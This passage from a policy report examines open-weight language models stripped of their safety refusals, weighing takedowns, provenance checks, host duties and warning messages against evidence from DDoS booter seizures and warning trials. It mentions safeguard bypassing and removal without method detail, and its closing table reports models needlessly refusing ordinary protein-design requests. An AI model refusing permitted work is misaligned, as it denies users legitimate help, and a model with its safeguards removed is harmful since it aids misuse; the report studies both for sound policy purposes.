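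Earlier criminal cases concerned what people did with AI tools. In October 2024 an English court jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. That year, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing and distributing obscene images of minors, which he had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator.

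In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had allegedly used stolen customer credentials to enter its hosted AI service, bypass its safeguards and sell access to others. Microsoft could rely on laws against computer intrusion because the group had used its systems. Someone who alters a downloaded model does not break into anyone's computer, so the developer would have to rely on the licence instead.

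None of these cases involved removing the refusals from an open-weight text model. If ten of the 3,471 original stripped models in 10a Labs' count had led to a penalty, the rate would be only 0.3%. If none had, a standard statistical rule would put the risk per model below about 0.09%, with 95% confidence. A producer who looked for examples would reasonably conclude that the risk of a penalty was slight. Deterrence seems to depend heavily on the chance of being caught, so raising the maximum sentence from three years to five would be unlikely to change many decisions.

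### Tracing a stripped model

Hosts and investigators could enforce rules more easily if they had a provenance record, which documents where a model came from and how people have changed it. Hugging Face has a field for naming the original model, but publishers fill it in themselves and can leave it blank. Developers can also sign their official releases cryptographically, so that a business can check that its copy is unaltered. Signing protects people who might download a stripped model by mistake, but it doesn't stop people who are looking for one.

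Fingerprinting identifies a model from its contents. The simplest fingerprint is a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. A host that has removed a model stripped of its safeguards can use the hash to block identical uploads. But changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, and so does compressing the model, as redistributors usually do.

More robust methods compare a model's weights, or its answers to selected questions, with those of known models. A model stripped of its safeguards usually still closely resembles the original, so the comparison can identify the parent even when the publisher has hidden it. It can't show who made the change or why, because a medical model that lost some of its refusals by accident would match its parent just as well.

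The host would therefore also have to test whether each model still refuses harmful requests, and even an accurate test would wrongly flag many models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host receives 100,000 uploads a month, of which 300 are stripped models. A test that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 270 stripped models and 997 others. Nearly four in five flags would be wrong, so the host would need people to review flagged models before removing any.

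Investigators who start from a harmful act have a harder job. De Gregorio notes that users of open-weight models can disable watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) and prevent their activity from being recorded. An EU duty to mark AI-generated content has applied to older systems since 2 December 2026, according to Cuatrecasas, but someone who has removed a model's refusals is unlikely to leave its watermark on.

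### Duties for hosts and inference providers

An inference provider is a company that runs AI models on its own computers and sells access to them. Inference providers and hosting sites are easier to regulate than anonymous producers because they are established businesses. Inference providers can also restore some protection by screening requests and answers, even if the model refuses nothing.

The case for such duties is strongest for child abuse images. The IWF, a British charity that finds such images online and works to have them taken down, called for EU action after finding more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. These totals depend partly on where the charity's analysts looked, and don't show how many of the images came from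 models with safeguards removed.

In November 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, proposed tougher rules on child abuse material, including AI-generated images, with fines of up to 10% of a platform's global revenue, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Osborne Clarke notes that ministers can now extend online safety duties to "AI services", internet services that can produce AI-generated content. Such an extension would cover many inference providers, which could then have to prevent illegal use of the models they run.

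The main danger is that hosts would remove too many models. A site risks prosecution if it keeps a prohibited model after learning about it, but loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless one. Defining prohibited models narrowly reduces this problem. Moderators can usually recognise a model advertised for making fake nude pictures, but they can't easily judge whether a text model's lack of refusals makes it dangerous.

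### The case against banning removal itself

A general ban on removing safeguards would turn many people who harm nobody into offenders, since producers of models with safeguards removed mostly advertise them for chat, fiction and sexual role-play. Enforcing the ban against people who remove safeguards privately would mean inspecting their computers.

Researchers would need an exemption, because measuring how well safeguards hold requires removing them. Britain's image-generator offences exempt criminal investigations, the security services and work for Ofcom, but not research in general. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a separate measure that allows organisations to test models' protections against abuse images. A scheme like this suits large developers and established charities better than an independent researcher who finds a weakness unexpectedly.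 The EU amendment protects red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find weaknesses) when it is done to check that the system complies with the ban on child abuse material.

Another objection to bans is that they limit free expression. The European Parliament and Council defend theirs as justified and narrow limits. Their ban on intimate images, for instance, covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. A ban on text models that answer every question would be much broader, because it would restrict a tool for all its users when only a few might do harm with the answers.

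American courts may reject even fairly narrow rules. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed a possession charge against the Wisconsin man, holding that the Constitution protected private possession of obscene material at home. The other charges stood, and the government appealed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a legal divide between the United States and Britain over AI-generated child abuse images. A model that is legal to publish in one country could therefore be a crime to possess in another.

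Some laws apply abroad but can be hard to enforce there. The British image-generator offences cover UK nationals and companies overseas, and the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. But an EU regulator would find it hard to collect a fine from a pseudonymous hobbyist on another continent, especially one who has broken no local law.

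For most text models, there is a better case for punishing harmful use than for banning the removal of safeguards. A ban would be no easier to enforce than the existing rules, and investigators would have to spread their time over thousands of harmless cases. A law against publishing a version of a model without safeguards would be easier to defend if that version could help someone kill large numbers of people, because punishing misuse afterwards would not undo the deaths or recall the copies. The law would not need to cover researchers who removed the safeguards in private.

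## Measured effects of taking down online services

When a model stripped of its safeguards violates a law or a platform's rules, the obvious response is to take it offline. There is little evidence on how well this works for AI models, but police have spent nearly a decade shutting down booters, illegal websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, and researchers have measured the results in detail. A DDoS attack floods a website or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working.

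Booters and stripped models both let beginners do something that used to take skill. A booter subscription starts at a few dollars a month. A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes, long enough to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. The big difference is that customers lose access to a booter when police seize it, whereas people who have already downloaded a stripped model keep their copies.

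### The seizures of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Visitors saw a police warning instead. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the effects in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 addresses, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 booters returned, with a median delay of 42 hours.

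Nine of those 11 had already come back after losing an address in December, so their operators were among the most determined. The 100% return rate therefore isn't evidence that seizures had become less effective.

Customers were slower to return than operators. The addresses seized in December had together attracted 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss of traffic at 80–90%, but part of that loss comes from the 23 booters that never reopened. Average daily visits per booter fell by nearly 60%, from about 470 for the original 48 to about 200 for the 25 that returned. This comparison is rough because booters varied greatly in size.

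Many customers probably didn't know where to find the sites' new addresses. Operators announced them on Telegram, a messaging service, but casual customers might not have been following them there. A popular directory of booters also closed after the December seizures. Three-quarters of the people who reached a police warning page, counted by IP address, visited only one of the seized sites. Very few used a public proxy, which suggests that most were not experienced criminals.

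To find out whether attacks fell too, Vu and colleagues used four sources covering July 2021 to June 2023. Many booters bounce small requests off badly configured servers, which send much larger replies to the victim. Two networks of decoys, Hopscotch and AmpPot, imitate these servers and record attempts to misuse them. NETSCOUT, a network security company, supplied attack alerts from its customers. The researchers also visited 207 booters every Monday and noted how many attacks each one reported carrying out.

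Comparing the weeks before and after a seizure would be misleading, because attacks follow long-term trends and school holidays. The researchers instead used an interrupted time series, which estimates how many attacks would have happened without the seizure. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected weekly attacks) = constant + trend + month effect + *c* × seizure

where "seizure" is 1 in the weeks under test and 0 in all others. If *c* is −0.5, attacks were e^−0.5, or 61%, of the number expected, a fall of 39%. The percentages below come from converting the published values of *c* in this way. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

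| Source | After the December 2022 seizures | After the May 2023 seizures | Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | −39%* | +27% | −37%* |
| AmpPot decoys | −43%* | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, the attack type most linked to booters | −16%* | +3% | −18%* |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | 0% | −9% |

Vu and colleagues summarise the December 2022 effect as a fall of 20–40% that lasted at most about six weeks. However, Hopscotch and NETSCOUT recorded falls of almost the same size a year earlier, when there had been no seizures (last column). The data cover only two Christmases, too few to establish what a normal one looks like. Vu and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound, because it may combine the effect of the seizures with an ordinary Christmas lull. All four sources show a significant fall in 2022, so the seizures probably did reduce attacks,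 but perhaps by much less than 40%.

The May result is also less clear than it first appears. The two decoy networks showed changes in opposite directions, and neither change is distinguishable from chance. A moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

The number of attacks recovered even though the booters that came back stayed unpopular. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, survived both rounds of seizures, and new small booters made up for the lost attacks. Some customers may also have switched to other methods of attack. The seizures therefore disrupted particular businesses much more than they reduced the supply of attacks.

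The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them about the law. These drew about 7,000 visits in two months, mostly in a short burst after the December seizures. The agency wanted to make customers distrust all booters. On HackForums, a large hacking forum, Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest than in earlier years and fewer claims that booters were legal. Some operators gave up, and one tried to sell the source code of a seized booter.

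### Arrests, sentences and a forum that closed its market

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues had earlier applied a similar model to attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 and found five significant falls.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its section for booters, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a 19-year-old for offences relating to vDOS, a booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
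| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of Mirai, a program used for DDoS attacks, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The court sentences had no consistent effect. The fall in attacks after the Mirai sentence was large overall but varied widely between countries, and other events at about the same time could have caused it. Arrests are hard to judge separately because police usually combined them with seizures.

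The HackForums result is the most relevant to hosting platforms. The forum's owner closed the section and banned adverts for booters after a phone call from an FBI agent. Although this only made booters harder to find and compare, and shut none of them down, attacks stayed low for longer than they did after police seized the largest booter. A replacement forum opened a few months later and attracted almost 800 members, far fewer than a forum of HackForums' size could reach.

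However, the section's closure may not explain the whole fall, because police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier. The researchers also looked for unusual dips in the data and then matched them to known events. There were about a dozen such events in under three years, so a dip had a fair chance of falling near one by coincidence. Differences between countries do give some support to a causal effect. For example, the December 2018 seizures had little effect in France, perhaps because many French customers used French-language booters.

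Estimates for that operation vary too. Collier and colleagues report that a separate study, described in APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), found a smaller reduction than they did. They suggest that the study missed seasonal effects because it covered only four months.

Attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% after the Webstresser seizure. Collier and colleagues attribute the rise to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the seizure. In December 2018 the FBI closed two of the three leading booters, and the remaining one ended up with about 60% of the market. If a host removed one large redistributor of stripped models, users might similarly gather around another, which would at least make the next removal more effective.

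Payment companies can also restrict access. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. The rest may have stopped or gone to another booter. The small inconvenience of changing payment methods evidently deterred many paying customers, although vDOS probably remained profitable. Most stripped models are free, so payment companies could put pressure only on businesses that sell access to them.

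### Search adverts and warning letters

Police can also try to reach customers before they buy. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA used Google adverts to tell people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, scaling both series to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend had a slope of 3.2 for British targets and 5.3 for American ones. While the adverts ran, the British slope fell to −0.1 and the American slope rose to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues concluded that the campaign had probably kept new users out of the market for seven or eight months, while Vu and colleagues describe the effect as lasting six months.

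The adverts cost a few thousand pounds, a small sum for such a large apparent effect, but they reached few people. In January 2018 Google displayed them about 12,700 times, and 517 people clicked. Most of the benefit would have had to come from people who saw an advert without clicking. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) point out in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that British police were also visiting suspected customers at home in the same period. Those visits may have caused some of the change.

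Moneva and Leukfeldt tested seven later campaigns, which police ran in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare each country with similar ones that had no adverts.

Five of the seven campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% during the Portuguese campaign but rose by 30% during one of the Dutch ones. Seven tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive, so neither result is strong evidence on its own. The Portuguese estimate was especially unreliable, because a week-by-week version of the analysis mostly showed increases.

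However, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Records from one booter showed that 48% of its attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands. If adverts persuaded a fifth of Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on Dutch targets would fall by only about 10%, which none of the seven comparisons could reliably detect. The adverts may have helped a little, but the striking British result has not been repeated.

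Police have also warned people individually. The Record's *Dutch police send warning letters to customers of DDoS booter service* describes letters sent to 29 people in October 2021, which threatened prosecution for any further attack. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people in Britain who had received a letter, a police visit or a place at a workshop. Respondents reported less offending afterwards. But only 23 of the 182 people invited took part, and people who were still offending had little reason to fill in a questionnaire sent through the police. Everyone surveyed had received an intervention, so the survey can't show what would have happened without one.

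In April 2026 Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated an operation in which police in 21 countries used warnings on a much larger scale. According to Paganini's *Operation PowerOFF* (2026), the authorities sent over 75,000 emails and letters to booter users, took down 53 web addresses and arrested four people. They also had more than 100 links removed, bought search adverts and attached warnings to cryptocurrency payments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, the American part of the operation included seizing services linked to eight addresses.

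These figures describe police actions and don't measure what happened to attacks afterwards. The seized databases contained more than 3 million accounts, so the warnings covered at most about one account in 40, though one person may have several accounts. An evaluation could compare people who received a warning with similar people who did not, provided the police recorded how they chose the recipients.

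Booters were still operating in September 2026, when the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser. The service had lost another address in 2022, and security experts said it had more than 550,000 users (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). That month, Woollacott reported that DDoS attacks might be becoming less frequent but more intense (2026, *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*). Police may therefore be deterring casual attackers while skilled ones do more damage, in which case a count of attacks would overstate the progress.

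Many booter customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal, and a warning can correct that mistake. Most people who download a stripped text model are breaking no law, so an advert or email to them would need another message, such as the risk of harm. The booter studies don't show whether that would work.

### Image models, pirated software and code that nobody can delete

Seizing a booter stops a service, but taking down a stripped model removes only one source of the file. Three other cases are more like taking down a model, although none has measurements as good as those for booters.

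The closest precedent is Civitai's ban, in May 2025, on image models that imitate real people. According to the news site 404 Media, users had saved many of the models beforehand and by July had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That figure doesn't show what share of the banned models moved, or whether people downloaded them as often as before. Civitai had offered sample pictures and a large audience interested in image generation, so models moved to obscure folders elsewhere may have lost most of their casual users. Comparing downloads before and after the ban would settle this.

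Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security teams use to test a company's defences by imitating attackers. Criminals use pirated copies for real attacks. In 2023 Fortra, which sells the program, obtained a US court order against servers running pirated copies, together with Microsoft and a health-sector security group. In June 2024 an international operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses, of which 593 went offline. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80% in two years.

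The 80% figure comes from the vendor, Fortra, which has a commercial interest in looking effective. The count also leaves out copies that attackers have hidden better and attackers who have switched to a rival tool. Even if the figure is right, the method would transfer only partly to AI. Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike have to communicate with the computers they control, which helps investigators find them. Investigators could find a website that runs a stripped model for customers in a similar way, but not a copy on someone's laptop.

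Tornado Cash shows what governments can do about software that nobody can delete. It is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from. Its core code runs on thousands of computers, and its developers had given up the power to change it. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions worked by making people and companies afraid to deal with it. The main website went offline, GitHub removed the code for a time, and some companies that handle Ethereum transactions refused to process any that involved Tornado Cash.

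Use of Tornado Cash fell sharply under the US Treasury's sanctions but never stopped. The North Korean hackers moved to another mixing service, then returned to Tornado Cash after US authorities seized the other service in late 2023. The sanctions most easily deterred the people who cared most about obeying the law. Americans who had used the program lawfully for privacy needed a government licence to withdraw their own money. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned the unchangeable code, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

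### Availability, convenience and harm

How successful these takedowns look depends on whether one measures availability to determined users, convenience for casual users, or harm.

| Action | Availability to a determined person | Convenience for casual users | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booter seizures, December 2022 | Back within days | Much lower at the seized booters | Fewer attacks for up to six weeks |
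| Closure of HackForums' booter section | Unchanged | Lower | Fewer attacks for 13 weeks |
| Civitai's ban | Thousands of models moved | Probably lower | Unknown |
| Action against pirated Cobalt Strike | Reduced, by the vendor's count | Probably lower | Unknown |
| Sanctions on Tornado Cash | Unchanged | Much lower | Laundering continued |

Convenience fell, or probably fell, in all five cases, and hosts of stripped models could change it more easily than any other factor. The instructions for many applications built on stripped models send users to a single online registry. If the registry removed its stripped models, those instructions would stop working for new users. The developer of a maintained application could point it to another source within minutes, but many small projects have no active developer and might stay broken permanently.

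Removing copies made by the three largest redistributors would have a similar effect. Other people could soon replace the popular copies, but replacing those of very large models would probably take longest because they are expensive to store and convert.

The booter studies suggest that one round of model removals might reduce casual use for several weeks. This estimate could be too optimistic, because a static file is easier to put back online than a working attack service. It could also be too pessimistic, because a host can keep removing new uploads, whereas police needed months to prepare each round of seizures.

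Timing matters even more for a file that people keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 new people a week download a stripped version of a model, and that a takedown reduces this to 300 a week for six weeks. If the takedown starts 40 weeks after the model's release, 36,000 people already have a copy. By week 46 the total is 37,800 instead of 41,400, a reduction of about 9%. If the takedown covers the first six weeks instead, 1,800 people have a copy by the end of it rather than 5,400, a reduction of two-thirds. Hosts that want to limit casual use should therefore concentrate on new and highly capable models rather than on removing old ones.

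These measures would do little to stop a determined criminal, who can take the time to search for a copy, but they could prevent some harm by people who act on impulse or give up easily. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the booter researchers, argues that turning booters from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals would itself be a win. The gain would be smaller for stripped models, because most of their casual users seem to have harmless aims, while nearly everyone who uses a booter attacks somebody.

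Much of the harm from takedowns would fall on legitimate users. One of the largest redistributors handles mostly ordinary models, so closing its account would remove a great many of them along with a few that have been stripped of safeguards. Hosts should remove individual files rather than close accounts. Security researchers and others with a good reason to use a stripped model would also lose their easiest source, although an approved-access scheme could restore access for some of them.

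A host could reduce these drawbacks by hiding stripped models from its search results and recommendations without deleting them. People with a direct link could still download the models, but people browsing would be less likely to find them. HackForums did something similar when it closed its booter section, and attacks fell for three months although every booter was still online. Google has removed booters from its results at the NCA's request, and they have almost disappeared from searches, but Vu and colleagues did not measure whether or how much this reduced attacks. A hosting platform could test the idea by hiding a random half of its stripped models and comparing downloads of the two halves over the following months.

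## Trials of warnings, rules and lawful alternatives

Hiding stripped models from search results makes them less convenient to get but doesn't give people a reason to avoid them. A warning on the download page, a clear rule or a lawful way to get the same thing could give them one. Researchers have tested online warnings in several randomised trials, mostly on people looking for sexual material, and some of the effects were large.

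### Excuses and how to remove them

In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza asked why many young offenders felt guilty about their offences and respected honest people. They concluded that such offenders accept society's rules in general but excuse themselves on particular occasions. In their account the excuse comes before the offence and makes it possible, so taking away the excuse might prevent the offence. The table applies their five kinds of excuse to safeguard removal.

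| Kind of excuse | What a producer might say | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | "What people do with it is up to them" | Make publishers state what the model is for |
| Denying injury | "I am only testing" | Offer an approved way to test |
| Denying the victim | "The company had it coming" | Describe the people whom misuse hurts |
| Condemning the critics | "These companies only want control" | Cut needless refusals |
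| Appealing to a higher loyalty | "Knowledge should be free" | Hard to answer with a message |

"I am only testing" is often true of safety researchers. "Someone else already published it" also denies that the release does harm, and it is largely correct about the tenth stripped version of a small model. A warning that treated these claims as lies would convince nobody. An appeal to conscience would have more force with the producer of the first stripped version of a new, highly capable model, who can't truthfully say that someone else already published it.

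A hosting site could apply Cornish and Clarke's techniques for removing excuses by stating whether it allows models with their safeguards removed, repeating the rule on its upload form, showing a message before each download and pointing people to a lawful alternative. It would have to state the rule first, because many producers of these models currently break neither a site's rules nor a licence, and so have nothing to excuse.

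Sykes and Matza's theory is hard to test, because researchers usually hear an excuse only after the offence, and the offender may not have thought of it until then. The theory also covers only people who accept the rule they are breaking, not those who need no excuse because they object to such restrictions on principle, like the developer of the late-2025 removal tool.

### Trials on fake websites

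Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, tested warnings on 528 men who did not know they were in an experiment. The team ran a working bodybuilding website with an advert for a fake site that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Some men who clicked the advert went straight to the fake site's entrance page. Others, chosen at random, first saw a full-screen warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version of the warning included a short animation of a man being arrested after he uploaded an image.

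Sixty percent of the men who saw no warning tried to enter the site, compared with 43% of those who saw the text and 38% of those who saw both the text and the animation. CrimeSolutions reports that 102 men saw no warning and 177 saw the text alone. With groups that small, the 17-point drop has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the text almost certainly worked, but its true effect could be as small as 5 points. The further 5-point drop with the animation could easily be due to chance.

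Men who got a warning also had to dismiss a full-screen message. No group saw a meaningless message, so the interruption alone may have deterred some men.

*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) studied 474 men trying to reach a site that advertised "barely legal" pornography, meaning adults who look younger. About three-quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with between 35% and 47% of those who saw one. Messages with a therapeutic theme did nearly as well as a deterrent one, and pictures didn't help. If different messages have similar effects, part of the benefit may come from making people pause.

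These results may also be less independent than they look, because the 2024 trial may share a control group with an earlier trial on the bodybuilding site. In the earlier trial, a warning about possible arrest cut attempts to enter from 73% to 48%, according to CrimeSolutions. Each trial had 100 unwarned men, and the two groups behaved almost identically.

All three trials recorded whether a man tried to enter one fake site. He could have found a real one five minutes later.

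### Warnings on real search pages

In March 2022 Pornhub introduced a chatbot called reThink for British users who searched for child abuse material. The chatbot appeared alongside a warning and directed people to a confidential counselling service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024) found in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* that these searches fell significantly while the chatbot was running. By August 2023 the site had displayed it 2.8 million times, which led to 1,656 requests for information and about 68 calls or chats with the service, or roughly one call or chat for every 41,000 displays.

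*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports the more impressive result that 82% of warned users did not search for such material again in the same session. But the evaluation had no randomised control group. Some people would have given up after one blocked search anyway, and others may have typed the term by accident. If 75% of users would have stopped without a warning, the warning and chatbot together stopped only another 7% of them. The downward trend also doesn't show whether people gave up searching or went to another site.

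Umbach and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, evaluated a change to Google's warning. Since 2013 Google had shown a box above the results of such searches, mostly telling people how to report illegal material. In February 2025 it changed the box in nine countries to emphasise the consequences of searching and offer links to help. Compared with five countries that had no box, the share of sessions with a repeat search fell by 3.8 percentage points. This is the effect of replacing an older warning with a better one, so the effect of having any warning could be larger. The result is fairly plausible but not secure, because news stories about abuse cases disturbed the comparison for two weeks, and a planned check within the same countries failed because the groups had different trends before the change. Only 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to help.

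The largest experiment on wording ran on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where users are much harder to trace. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.1 million searches for banned terms over 140 days in 2025. Ahmia blocked the results of these searches and showed a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. For the last 70 days it rotated nine messages, one a day, except on every tenth day, when it chose a message at random for each search.

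On the seven days when messages were assigned at random, people clicked for help after 12.2% of neutral messages. All eight other messages had higher click rates. The most effective one emphasised that viewing such images adds to the harm done to children, and its click rate works out at nearly 20%. Because the assignment was random, the differences must have come from the wording.

Overall, the share of warnings that led to a click for help rose from 8.7% before the campaign to 15.7% during it, but Ahmia had also simplified the page. The neutral message drew more clicks than the old page had, which suggests that the new layout accounts for about half the rise.

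The number of banned searches did not detectably change. The estimated odds that a search would trigger a warning fell by 8%, with a plausible range from a 25% fall to a 13% rise, so a modest benefit is still possible. Everyone who made a banned search saw some kind of warning both before and during the campaign, so the experiment could not show what happens without one. Comparing the messages day by day was also a weak test of deterrence, because someone put off by Monday's message would be missing from Tuesday's count, when a different message was shown.

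*Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by Protect Children, the Finnish charity involved in the experiment, adds a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for abuse material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. This figure combines people who said they changed their behaviour with people who said they only reflected on it, which is easy to claim.

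People can also misjudge which warnings work. In an earlier survey, people expected messages about self-control and distress to be best at encouraging others to seek help, but on Ahmia, messages about distress drew the fewest clicks of the eight. A platform that wants to know which warning works should test several on its own users, since a focus group could easily choose the wrong one.

### Clicks, and visitors who are not people

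*Alerting consciences to reduce cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) compared four Google adverts aimed at people in the Netherlands who searched for ways to carry out DDoS attacks on games. A social message, "DDoS ruins it for everyone", drew clicks from 9.3% of the people who saw it at the top of the results. A message that such attacks are illegal drew 7.6%. An invitation to win fairly by training for competitions had the lowest rate, 5.4%.

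Google rotated the adverts without fully randomising them, but the larger problem is that clicks are a poor measure of whether the adverts prevented attacks. About 85% of the people who clicked left the next page at once, and the study did not measure attacks. Judged by clicks, an advert fails if someone reads that DDoS attacks are illegal and closes the browser, as the police wanted, and succeeds if someone clicks out of curiosity and then launches an attack. The social advert may well be the better one, but the click rates don't show it. Clicks on Ahmia are more meaningful because they led to a source of help, though nobody knows how many people finished the programme or stopped searching.

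Trials of warnings shown to computer intruders have mostly found no effect. Researchers set up decoy computers and showed some intruders a banner stating that unauthorised use is illegal and that the system records what users do. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) found that the banner made visits shorter but no less frequent. Later trials found little or no change in what intruders did once inside, and CrimeSolutions rates the method "Ineffective".

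Vetterl (2020), in *Honeypots in the age of universal attacks and the Internet of Things*, repeated the experiment for a year and added a group of computers that displayed meaningless Latin-style text of the same length as the warning. Neither text had a significant effect, even on the length of visits. In 3,619 of the 3,795 visits, the intruder typed nothing by hand. In another year-long experiment, Vetterl asked everyone who logged in to type a single digit, and only 99 of 78,493 logins passed the test. The rest were almost certainly automated programs, which a warning can't make feel guilty or afraid of arrest.

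The banner trials therefore provide very little evidence about whether warnings deter people. They do show that anyone testing warnings on AI models, which programs also download, would have to separate people from scripts before counting anything. The warning would also have to appear in the command-line tool, because people who install a stripped model from an online registry with a single command never see a web page.

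### Whether the results transfer

Many of the warnings in these trials could refer to a serious crime. Even the "barely legal" sites, which claimed to show adults, were close enough to child abuse that a mention of arrest was alarming. Downloading a text model stripped of its safeguards is usually legal, so a warning that mentioned arrest would be false, and users would soon find out.

An honest message could say that the model will help with requests that might hurt other people, or that publishing a copy gives it to everyone, including criminals. On Ahmia, messages about harm did best at getting people to click for help, but in the earlier trial on the bodybuilding site, they had only small and statistically unreliable effects on attempts to enter. Users with harmless purposes, such as a novelist who wants help with a murder scene, may also reasonably conclude that the message doesn't apply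 to them.

The men on the bodybuilding site also came across the advert while reading about something else, but many people who download a stripped model have searched for one by name and will be harder to put off. Someone who follows a link out of curiosity is more like the men in the trials. Producers are the least like those men, because they have usually spent hours on a model before they reach the upload page.

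A warning could even make a stripped model more attractive. Bada and colleagues list the appeal of forbidden fruit among the ways crime prevention can backfire, and many producers already advertise that their models refuse nothing. For these reasons, a warning on a model page would probably achieve less than the 17-point drop in the 2022 trial. A small effect seems more likely, but that is a guess, and a hosting platform could measure the effect with little effort.

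### A trial on a download page

A platform could assign each account at random to one of four groups and keep it in that group whenever the user visits a stripped model's page. The first group would see the usual page. The second would have to dismiss a neutral notice, which would measure the effect of interruption alone. The third would see a message about harm, and the fourth an offer of an alternative, such as an intact model that rarely refuses requests for fiction.

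The main outcome should be whether the account downloads any stripped model within 30 days. Counting only downloads of the first model would make the warning look successful even when someone downloaded a different stripped model instead. The platform should also record how many people take up the alternative and how many later publish a stripped model.

If 40% of visitors would normally download a model, the platform would need about 9,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 38%. That should be feasible for a large platform, because researchers have counted tens of millions of downloads of such models. A similar trial on the upload page would be much less precise. About 92 new producer accounts appeared each month after the late-2025 tool came out, so a year-long trial would include only about 1,100. If half of them would normally publish, the trial could reliably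 detect only a drop of at least about 8 percentage points. By the copying arithmetic, even an 8-point drop would hardly affect availability.

A fall in downloads would show that a warning changes behaviour, but not that it prevents harm. The platform could not see people who went to another site, although it could survey a sample of them. It also couldn't tell whether the people who stopped were novelists or fraudsters.

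### Fewer needless refusals

A developer can also give people fewer reasons to want a stripped model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured needless refusals in biology with 47 sets of three requests about protein design. Within each set, the task stayed the same but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to a protein from a dangerous organism. The researchers also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse. They tested 19 models on both groups of requests in May 2026. The table shows the share of requests that five of the open-weight models refused.

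| Model | Ordinary human protein | High-risk target, with a research purpose | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 8.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Nemotron's results show that a model can refuse most clearly harmful requests without turning away ordinary researchers. DeepSeek's model also had no needless refusals, but only because it refused almost nothing. A developer that reports a low rate of needless refusals should therefore also report how often its model refuses harmful requests.

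Stricter refusals don't always make a model safer. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, up from 33.3% for the previous version, although that version already refused every request about a high-risk target.

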